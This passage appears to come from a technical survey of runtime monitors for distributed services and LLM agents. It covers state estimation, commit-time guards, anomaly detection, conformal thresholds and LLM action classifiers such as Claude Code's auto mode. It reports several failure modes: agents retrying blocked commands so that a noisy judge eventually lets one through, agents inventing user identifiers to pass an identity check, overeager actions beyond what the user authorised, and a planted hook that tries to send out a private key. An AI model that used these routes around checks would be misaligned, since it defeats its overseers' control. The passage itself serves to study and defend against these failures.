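Bollig also had an AI coding agent write rules from short prose descriptions. All six finished workflows gave the right results in his tests. In one run, the agent first placed the "since" operator outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong participant's history. The agent's own tests revealed the mistake. None of the tasks required distinguishing between versions of the code.

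The Committer always has enough information to follow a rule of this kind, and anyone who later has the same trace can check whether it did. But the rule does not keep faulty code out. To do so, the Committer would have to request the TestRunner's current status, and the TestRunner would have to keep that status unchanged until the merge commits.

### Predicting and correcting a state estimate

Causal Past Logic works with values that some agent has recorded. Often no agent records the relevant fact, because a service may crash without reporting it. A monitor can then work as a model-based agent, a program that keeps an estimate of conditions it cannot observe directly and a model of how events change them. It updates the estimate by predicting the effect of an event and then correcting the prediction with the next observation.

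The Bayes filter is the standard mathematical form of this update. Let b(x) be the probability the monitor assigns to state x, u the latest event and o the next observation.

- Predict: b⁻(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) · b(x)
- Correct: b(x′) = P(o | x′) · b⁻(x′) / Σᵧ P(o | y) · b⁻(y)

The first line adds up the probabilities of all the ways the system could have reached state x′. The second gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, then divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

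Take a service that is either healthy or failed, with invented numbers. The monitor starts with a 2 per cent probability that the service has failed. Engineers then install a new configuration, an event that breaks a healthy service 5 per cent of the time and never repairs a failed one. The predicted probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. Next, a health check times out. Checks time out 90 per cent of the time when the service has failed and 10 per cent of the time when it is healthy. The corrected probability is

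0.9 × 0.069 / (0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.931) = 0.0621 / 0.1552 ≈ 0.40.

One timeout therefore raises the estimate from 7 to 40 per cent, so the service is still probably healthy. A second timeout would raise it to about 86 per cent if the two timeouts are independent. If one network fault caused both, the second adds almost no information, and a monitor that treats them as independent becomes far too confident. A monitor can also become overconfident when the rates it assumes no longer hold. During the DynamoDB outage, load-balancer health checks began to fail on healthy machines, so a filter that still assumed a 10 per cent timeout rate would have classified many working machines as failed.

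The state machine for the deletion rule performs only the first of the two steps. After apply(e, p), it sets the active plan to p with certainty and never checks this against the actual record. If the trace is missing an event, the estimate can stay wrong until the next installation on that endpoint. A monitor that also reads the live pointer from time to time can correct the error.

### State kept as text in a language model's context

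Language-model agents also update a state as they work. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of perception, reasoning, action, feedback and state update. It separates each agent's local state from the state of the whole system, which includes shared results and failure records. In many agents, however, the state is just the text of the conversation so far, and the model rereads it to determine whether a step is done. The model doesn't attach a probability to its answer, and engineers have no separate prediction or correction to inspect.

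Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how well this works in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. Their agents handled simulated procurement projects, with steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, changed some prerequisites and mentioned finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each requested step once, refuse blocked or cancelled steps, and repeat a finished step only on an explicit order. The whole project counted as failed if the agent made a single mistake. A program, rather than a language model, scored the runs by matching exact codes.

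The researchers compared four ways of telling the agent the state of the task. The first was the conversation alone. The second added an accurate checklist at every turn. The third replaced the checklist with an instruction for the current request, such as "already done", which a separate state machine worked out. The fourth gave the same instruction and also refused any action the state machine did not permit. Each figure below is the share of 128 ten-step projects completed without a mistake.

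| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The weak effect of the checklist is the most surprising result, because the checklist was always correct, whereas the state machine depended on a language model's reading of the project description. Having the right information in the context is evidently not enough to make a model act on it. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again with a new order number. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. An agent that kept its own unverified record completed 70 per cent of the ten-step projects, more than the agent with the accurate checklist.

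Some of these gaps depend on the model and on the scoring. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, instruction and enforcement no longer differed significantly. When it did not reason, its advantage from enforcement was also not significant under a second scoring method, which did not count a step as carried out if the agent only cited the step's code while refusing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable model in the study, completed all 32 of its test projects from the conversation alone when it reasoned and the description stated that each step should be performed only once.

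Enforcement works whether or not the agent obeys, but it depends on an accurate state estimate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the state machine's records. With fewer than one expected error per project, success fell from 98 to 72 per cent, and with about two it fell to 41 per cent. They also had another model reword the user's requests. The component that matches each request to a step still agreed with the script 97.6 per cent of the time, or about one misread request per 44-turn project, but success under enforcement fell from 100 to 78 per cent. Unlike the Bayes filter, the state machine treats its estimate as certain, so a single wrong entry can block correct work with no way to override it.

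Enforcement helped on one outside benchmark and hurt on another. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the airline's policy. PM-Bench tests whether an agent recognises from free text that the time for a planned action has come. Qwen3.6-35B scored 72 per cent when it was shown the record, 63 per cent with the conversation alone, and 55 per cent when the system enforced the matching component's decisions. With enforcement, the system refused about 22 choices per run, including 17 correct ones. The study therefore supports strict enforcement where violations are common and recorded facts determine whether an action is allowed. If the decision depends on interpreting language, showing the agent the record is safer, at least for these models.

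### When the state changes between check and commit

A check is valid only if the state it read still holds when the action commits, so even a perfect state estimate can be out of date by the time the monitor acts on it. The delayed Enactor's check failed because the state changed before its action committed. This risk is greater for language-model agents, which may take seconds or minutes to act on a record after reading it.

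A common remedy is a version check at commit. Every record has a version number that goes up with each change. A program that reads version 17 sends its write with the condition "only if the version is still 17", and the database tests the condition and makes the change as one indivisible step. The method requires no knowledge of what the record means, but it blocks the write even if the record's only changes since the read were harmless.

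Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much this costs. They defined sixteen operations of the kind that agents perform on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and built them on the database system PostgreSQL. A second program changed something just before the agent's write took effect. Some changes made the pending action unsafe, while others did not matter. For an agent about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation, the three main guards respond as follows:

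| Change before commit | Global guard: has anything changed? | Version guard: has this record changed? | Predicate guard: do the required facts still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | block | block | block |
| An audit field on the snapshot changes | block | block | allow |
| Another program writes a monitoring note elsewhere | block | allow | allow |

The main test included 3,520 scripted decisions per guard, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change. The paper's "guard precision" requires both no unsafe writes and no blocks after harmless changes, so it is stricter than precision defined as the share of blocks that are correct.

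| Guard | Unsafe writes (all decisions) | Blocks after a harmless change | Safe completions (all decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

By these figures, the version guard blocked 1,600 unsafe writes and 1,280 harmless ones, so about 56 per cent of its blocks were correct. That percentage depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers fixed in advance.

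A separate check immediately before the write gave no protection, because the second program always made its own write between the two. When the researchers instead let other programs write at random moments, the same arrangement led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts. Someone testing it under ordinary load could easily mistake it for safe.

The version guard works only if the version number comes from a reliable source. In a further test, language models proposed the actions and supplied the expected version number. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes that number happened to match the new version, so the database accepted an action based on outdated information. Across three models, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded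 the version at the time of reading and ignored the model's number.

A blocked agent also needs accurate information about the current state, or it may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested this on cases where no retry was safe. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried after 48.2 per cent of blocks. When they were given the true current state instead, the rate fell to 26.6 per cent. It fell to 5.2 per cent when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when they were told which condition.

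The predicate guard has the best results in the table, but it checks only the conditions that someone has written down. The researchers added five hazards that the written conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it. The predicate guard let all five through. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record in question, but missed the two in which the relevant change was in a different table. The zeros in the results table are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same team developed the guards, the conditions and the checker for one set of tasks.

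One of the two hazards that every guard missed closely resembles the DynamoDB outage. An agent is about to delete a file that nothing refers to when another program adds a reference to it. The file's own record does not change, so its version stays the same. Making the delete command search for references helped only when the new reference had already committed. When the two operations overlapped, the database could run the search on a slightly older view of the data, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. The researchers stopped every unsafe deletion by making both programs take the same lock first and having the deleting program search for references only after it held the lock. This raised the median deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

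The records of plan 110 likewise did not change when Enactor A pointed the endpoint back to them, so a version check would have found nothing wrong and the clean-up would still have deleted them. Enforcing the deletion rule would require every program that installs or deletes a plan to take the same lock before reading which plan is in use, and to hold it until its change has committed.

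## How learned monitors reach a verdict and where they get it wrong

A program can check the deletion rule by looking up a single fact, which plan an endpoint is using. Other constraints depend on facts that no database holds. If a user asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, no record shows whether the user meant only the copies on their own machine or also those on the shared server. A learned monitor estimates the answer from examples. Most turn their input into a score, such as a probability or a distance from normal behaviour, and raise an alarm or block the action when the score passes a threshold.

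### Anomaly detectors on telemetry

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a running system sends out, such as error rates, response times and counts of failed lock attempts. An anomaly detector takes these numbers as input and computes how far they are from their usual values. A simple score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the latest value, μ the usual average and σ the standard deviation, which measures how far values normally stray from the average. Suppose an Enactor normally fails to obtain its lock twice an hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and now fails 11 times. The score is 6, so a detector with a threshold of 4 outputs an alarm. More elaborate detectors use a neural network to predict the next measurements and take the size of the prediction error as the score.

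The score shows only how unusual the numbers are. In the DynamoDB outage, the deletion of plan 110 would have looked like any other clean-up. A harmless event, such as a sale that doubles an online shop's traffic, can score very high. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) draws on several years of work on monitoring software changes and argues that most general health metrics are irreducibly noisy, and that applying them to every service leads to poor precision and engineers who tire of the alarms.

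### Models that forecast a coming violation

A forecasting monitor predicts the quantity that defines a violation, so its warning concerns one particular constraint. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, apply the idea to an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. If c is the true distance in metres, the safety metric at time t is

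y(t) = |c(t)| − 5

and a violation occurs when y reaches zero. The monitor's input consists of the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the neural network, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. From these it computes a probability distribution for y at each of the next few time steps. It outputs a warning if the pessimistic end of the distribution reaches zero, even when the most likely value is safe. For example, the middle forecast might put the aircraft 4.1 metres from the line, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 5.2 metres. A monitor that uses the 5 per cent tail would warn.

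Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models in simulations of this task and of a car keeping to its lane. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, those just far enough ahead for the system to react. Longer forecasts give the system more time, but models that predict one step at a time base each prediction on the previous one, so their errors accumulate.

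For the DNS records, a suitable metric would be how many plans behind the newest one an Enactor's plan is, minus the number at which the clean-up deletes a plan. Forecasting that difference could have produced a warning while Enactor A was still waiting for its lock. But someone would have had to choose the metric beforehand, and the DynamoDB team had not imagined that an Enactor's plan could be that old.

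### Language models that judge actions and traces

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which a translation dates to 25 March 2026, says that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and gradually stop reading them. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks each action instead. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

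Fixed rules first let through tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. The classifier receives most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Its input is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, together with instructions that contain more than twenty block rules, some exceptions, and a description of which places count as trusted. The computation has two stages:

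1. The model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The model either lets the agent proceed or blocks the action and gives a reason. Its instructions are to judge a command by what it will do rather than how it looks, so a harmless-looking script that assembles a destructive command should count as destructive. It is also supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

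The classifier also judges traces. When an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did before the results go back to the agent. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results.

A judge that reads only the command has to infer its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, allowed a command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. The paper's approver first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives the language model a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command without reading the program. The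 median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This method works for effects inside the sandbox, but it can't show how another service will respond to a real message.

### Standing agents that watch one component

A standing agent runs continuously or starts at every alarm, and chooses which logs and measurements to query next. Congdon quotes Anthropic's engineers describing agents they call superfans, each of which watches the health of a single component, such as a cache or the queue of code changes waiting to be merged. Based on their own impression rather than a measured detection rate, the engineers say these agents detect subtle and novel problems that make their conventional alerts "seem one-dimensional by comparison".

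Two other self-reported accounts give more detail. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes the agent that responds first when the company's automated builds and tests fail. It reads the team's alert channels, logs, metrics, code and a file of lessons from past incidents. A lead agent sends subagents to investigate different sources and combines their findings. The system decides whether to wake the engineer on duty, then reports the likely cause. The first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

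This agent proposes code changes, which the engineer on duty reviews, merges and deploys, and it advises people when to take machines out of use or add capacity. When a colleague told the engineer one evening that about 44 tests weren't running, Claude traced the problem to a feature flag (a switch that turns on new behaviour without a new release) that had been on since that morning. A person reversed the flag, and Claude checked the result. The same engineer also runs a separate agent that isn't restricted in this way. It uses his permissions to turn feature flags up or down automatically during a rollout.

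Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the service behind a set of AI coding tools, uses a similar agent to investigate alarms. Somarouthu (2026) explains in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that a program starts one agent session for each ticket. The agent matches the ticket against 107 written playbooks, queries logs and metrics, rules out competing explanations and posts a diagnosis with links to the evidence. One overnight diagnosis took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The agent has read-only credentials for the production accounts, and 96.9 per cent of its tool calls only read data. It can write to the ticket and draft new playbooks, but an engineer reviews the playbooks and decides what to do about the incident.

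These figures measure speed and are weak evidence of accuracy. The Anthropic engineer concedes that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time, but gives no rate of wrong diagnoses or missed incidents. Read-only access limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis, though an engineer who trusts the diagnosis may still make the wrong repair.

Congdon's own prototype gives the language model a smaller role. One agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, a conventional program carries it out, and another agent investigates the alarms. He found that this produced much cleaner signals than having an agent watch continuously, and used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

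### Thresholds and base rates

With a lower threshold, a monitor catches more violations but also stops more permitted actions. The tolerable number of false blocks depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are violations. The earlier example of 1,000,000 actions, 10 of them violations, can serve as one day's load. The false block rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the monitor now catches 95 per cent of the violations instead of 90.

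- Correct blocks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False blocks: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94 per cent

Reviewing one day's blocks at two minutes each would take a person almost 34 hours. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all ten violations, only 0.99 per cent of its blocks would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to wrongly block no more than about one in 105,000 permitted actions.

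Checking blocked actions a second time can reduce false blocks. Auto mode gives each check a different instruction rather than a different numerical threshold. Anthropic published the following rates with the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In "overeager" actions, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Permitted actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
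|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks but also lets through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If a second check had the same effect in the example above, about 47 false blocks and 8.4 correct ones would remain each day. Precision would rise from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and roughly one more violation would be missed each day.

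### Conformal calibration: setting a threshold from a limit on misses

Engineers can also derive the threshold from the miss rate they are willing to accept. Conformal calibration does this by ranking scores from past cases, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies it to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. MPC is model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of each plan.

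The aircraft's neural network learned to estimate its position from images taken on clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs, it started to rain after 20 seconds. The estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. Fallback-Safe MPC is designed to detect such a failure and switch to a fallback that doesn't need the camera:

1. The designers decide how large an error in the position estimate the normal controller can tolerate. A larger error counts as a fault.
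2. An anomaly detector produces a signal at each time step, with higher values for less trustworthy estimates.
3. The designers run trials in the new conditions and record the signal in runs that contain faults.
4. They use these records to set the threshold.
5. In operation, a signal above the threshold triggers the fallback. The controller always keeps open a route to a state in which it can remain safe without the camera. For a drone, this could mean standing still on the ground.

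The whole arrangement guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every step of a run, up to a set duration. The designers choose δ, the risk they accept.

The basic calculation for step 4 uses one score from each faulty run. With n such runs, the designers compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and set the threshold at the kth lowest score. With 99 faulty runs and δ = 5 per cent, k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next faulty run is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if the score falls in one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a miss is 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 faulty runs at the same δ, k is zero, and only a monitor that always raises an alarm can meet the limit.

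A single run involves many checks on nearly identical images, so designers can't count each image as a separate case. Sinha and colleagues therefore adapted an existing conformal method to cover all the checks in a run jointly.

The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. It holds even if the anomaly signal is unrelated to the faults, but the threshold is then so low that the monitor triggers the fallback in almost every run. The guarantee is also an average over all faults. If snow causes 3 per cent of them, a monitor with a 5 per cent miss rate could miss every fault caused by snow.

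The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information and the live run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Live conditions may differ from those in which the neural network was trained, but they must match those of the calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an aircraft trained on American runways that makes some calibration flights in Europe before it enters service there. Suppose those flights included rain but no fog, and 30 per cent of the faults in fog have scores below the threshold. The monitor then misses 30 per cent of faults in fog, which the calculation does not show.

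For interacting services, exchangeability can fail even when the environment stays the same. An agent that rewrites a blocked command and tries again is responding to the monitor's last verdict, so its actions are no longer like the ones engineers collected for calibration.

### Distribution shift after a software release

Services change much more often than runways. *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, an article on the Japanese technology news site @IT, says that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. What a detector learned in May about how often the merge queue normally fills up would have been of little use in September.

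A new release can make a detector raise false alarms or miss real faults. If the new version deliberately retries its locks more often, a detector trained on the old version raises false alarms on every machine. Engineers can retrain it on data from the first days after the release, but if the release contains a fault, the detector learns the fault as normal behaviour. The engineer in *Claude on call* has Claude analyse the first few days of a new service's data to propose alert rules. This saves guesswork, but the rules will be less reliable if those days aren't typical.

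About 70 per cent of outages come from changes to a live system, according to a rule of thumb that Congdon quotes from Google's book on running large services. By that estimate, a monitor's calibration is least reliable when failures are most likely. *Claude on call* gives a sample rule that pages the engineer on duty if the error rate stays above 2 per cent for more than five minutes, except during a known deployment. The exception prevents many false alarms, but nobody is paged about a fault the deployment causes, at least until the deployment window ends.

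Updating a monitor can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used a first set of attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository. On a second set, which Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The improvement was much larger than the loss, but a team that retested only the old misses would not have found the new ones.

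### Different verdicts on identical input

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model may allow an action on one reading and block it on the next, because it usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Few studies repeat their tests enough to show how often this happens. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong code changes, repeated its reviews twenty times. This was enough to show only that the verdicts of Opus, the largest model tested, flip less than about 16 per cent of the time. The study did not measure the rate for the smaller models.

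Inconsistent verdicts on the same command matter most when an agent can try again. Suppose a monitor lets a dangerous command through on 10 per cent of readings. If the readings are independent, an agent that submits the command three times has a 1 − 0.9³ chance, or about 27 per cent, of getting it through at least once. A miss rate measured with one reading per action therefore understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

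Comparing answers from several models can also help. Somarouthu's team puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a sign that the agent needs more evidence. But agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models may make the same mistakes.

### Long traces

An agent session can contain hundreds of actions, and the message that makes an action permissible may be near the beginning. A monitor that rereads the whole session before each verdict also has more to process each time. If each of 200 actions adds 500 tokens, the monitor processes about 10 million tokens in total by the end of the session. Storing intermediate results reduces the computation, but the monitor still has to find the relevant passage.

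Shorter input can improve accuracy. When Anthropic's engineers added the agent's messages and tool output to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, and they think the extra length was part of the reason. The sandbox report in *Shall We Approve?* has a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace of the same effects. Shortening the input can also remove a detail the monitor needs, so the program that selects the input becomes part of the monitor and can cause misses too.

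Auto mode's block rate stayed flat over long sessions in Anthropic's August 2026 tests, while human reviewers got worse. The researchers recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence that long sessions do not make auto mode worse at catching violations that consist of a single obvious command. The tests do not cover violations that build up over many steps, such as two permitted changes an hour apart that are harmful only in combination. Many coordination constraints concern such combinations.

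### Persuasive text from the monitored component

An agent explains its actions as it works, and a language model that judges those actions may accept a false explanation. The agent may believe the explanation itself because it misunderstood the user, for example when it says that the user approved a deletion or that a shared resource belongs to the agent.

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or its descriptions of those calls. It doesn't receive tool output either, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

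Withholding text from the classifier can remove evidence it needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up. Delegation creates another gap, because the main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where the user's messages would normally be. Every task would therefore appear to have the user's approval if a monitor read only the subagent's trace. To address this, auto mode also checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the trace still shows that the main agent chose it.

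Standing agents can't use the same protection, since they work mainly from logs, tickets and chat messages that other programs and people wrote. If a wrong statement enters their long-term notes, it can affect many later investigations. The Kiro agent stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every future session, and Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for capturing these lessons was once too indiscriminate about what it accepted.

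### How often a deployed classifier is wrong

Auto mode's miss rate of 17 per cent for real overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The engineers tried different instructions to correct this, but found none that did more good than harm.

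The newer figures are from August 2026. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11 per cent, while the testers caught 13.6 per cent. On Apollo's attacks, the improvements reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent across both sets combined. These rates don't form a trend, because the tests differ. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an overeager one that the user partly requested, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as the miss rate for real traffic.

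The August announcement doesn't update the false block rate. It says that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the earlier false block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 permitted tool calls would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block. Without a check of the individual blocks, the figure doesn't show whether they were correct.

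Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in a test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises at second hand. It stopped only 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, a miss rate of 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions. The test covered a narrow set of tasks designed to be difficult, and another Claude model did most of the grading, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The classifier missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions that reached it, but 51 of the 115 misses never reached it. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review because the user can inspect and reverse them later. If another service acts on an edited file before then, reversing the edit doesn't undo what that service did.

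## What a monitor does when it finds a violation

Correctly detecting a violation protects a system only if the monitor responds in time, and the response itself can do damage. The possible responses differ in what they depend on and what they can break.

| Response | What it needs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person or program that reacts in time | Nothing directly, but the violation goes ahead |
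| Block | A verdict before the commit, and a caller that can handle a refusal | Leaves a multi-step operation half done, or sets off retries |
| Delay | Somewhere to hold the action, and a time limit | Makes other services wait, and the action may be out of date on release |
| Rate-limit | Actions that do harm only in large numbers | Turns away permitted requests, and lets a single harmful action through |
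| Undo | A record of the earlier state and a way back to it | Can overwrite later changes, and can't reach effects outside the system |
| Switch to a fallback | A simpler behaviour that can still rescue the system | Loses functions for a time, and may flip back and forth |

An alert is the least intrusive response a monitor can make, but it achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31 per cent of the runs, something had flagged a deviation but no response removed the error. In 72 per cent, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that were saved by an alert, so it can't show how often alerts work.

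### What a correct block can break

Suppose an online shop lets a customer exchange an item for a more expensive one in three steps:

1. Payments charges the difference in price.
2. Warehouse cancels the old parcel.
3. Warehouse sends out the new item.

The monitor blocks step 3 because another customer has reserved the last unit. The block is correct, but the customer has paid more and has no parcel on the way. If the program treats the refusal as a temporary fault, it will keep resubmitting step 3. If it restarts the whole exchange, it will charge the customer twice.

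Delays can also bring two services to a standstill. One rule might delay every refund until Warehouse has stopped the parcel, so that no customer gets both the money and the goods. Another might delay every instruction to stop a parcel until Payments has issued the refund, so that no customer ends up with neither. With both rules in force, Payments and Warehouse wait for each other forever when a customer cancels an order. A time limit on each delay ends the wait, but someone still has to decide which action goes ahead when the time runs out.

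Language-model agents add another difficulty because they may look for a way around a block. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested safety checks on two fairly small models using τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The checks intercepted up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely. The agents often invented user identifiers to get past the mandatory identity check.

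The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has replicated it independently. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark conflict with it. Qwen3-32B completed about twice as many tasks within the policy when Agent-C rejected bad calls and had the model write new ones, so blocking doesn't have to reduce the number of completed tasks. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent can find a permitted way to do the task, and the experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that naming the failed condition at least stops it from retrying blindly.

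The survey recommends rules that apply to the whole plan instead of single actions. In the exchange example, the monitor would check the stock before Payments charges anything. That would prevent most half-finished exchanges, but another customer could still take the last unit between steps 1 and 3 unless the program reserves it at the start.

### Delaying an action until there is more evidence

Sometimes a monitor can't tell whether an action is harmful until it sees what follows. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls every file change and network request that leaves the machine.

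In the paper's example, an agent sets up a software project by following an attacker's guide. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would obstruct ordinary work. KAIROS writes the hook to a copy of the files that only the agent can use, and the agent continues working. When the hook runs, it tries to send the user's private key, which a fixed policy forbids. A language model then reads the trace and discards the hook.

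How long KAIROS can wait depends on the action:

- It can stage a file change in the copy and apply or discard it later.
- It can hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply, provided the agent doesn't need the real one yet.
- If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, KAIROS has to decide before sending the request.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Agents completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks, about as many as without any defence. A stricter version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was not measurably safer, and its agents completed only 42.7 per cent of harmless tasks.

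Staging is harder to use between services. While KAIROS holds a change, other services keep working from the old state, and they may make changes that conflict with the held change before KAIROS releases it. The monitor would then have to check the constraint again at commit.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture hands control to a simpler component when the one choosing the actions has become unreliable, because blocking a single action would not be enough. Lui Sha, the computer scientist who originated it, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates it with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, but it is only allowed to rearrange the items. A checker then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program gives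 a wrong answer or runs out of time, a slow but verified program does the sorting, so the result is always correct.

For a machine in motion, a checker often can't establish whether a command is the right one. It can still establish whether the machine would remain in a condition from which the simple controller could rescue it. A Simplex system therefore has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
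- The baseline controller is simple and verified, and serves as the fallback.
- The decision module, also verified, chooses which of them is in control.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which have over 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

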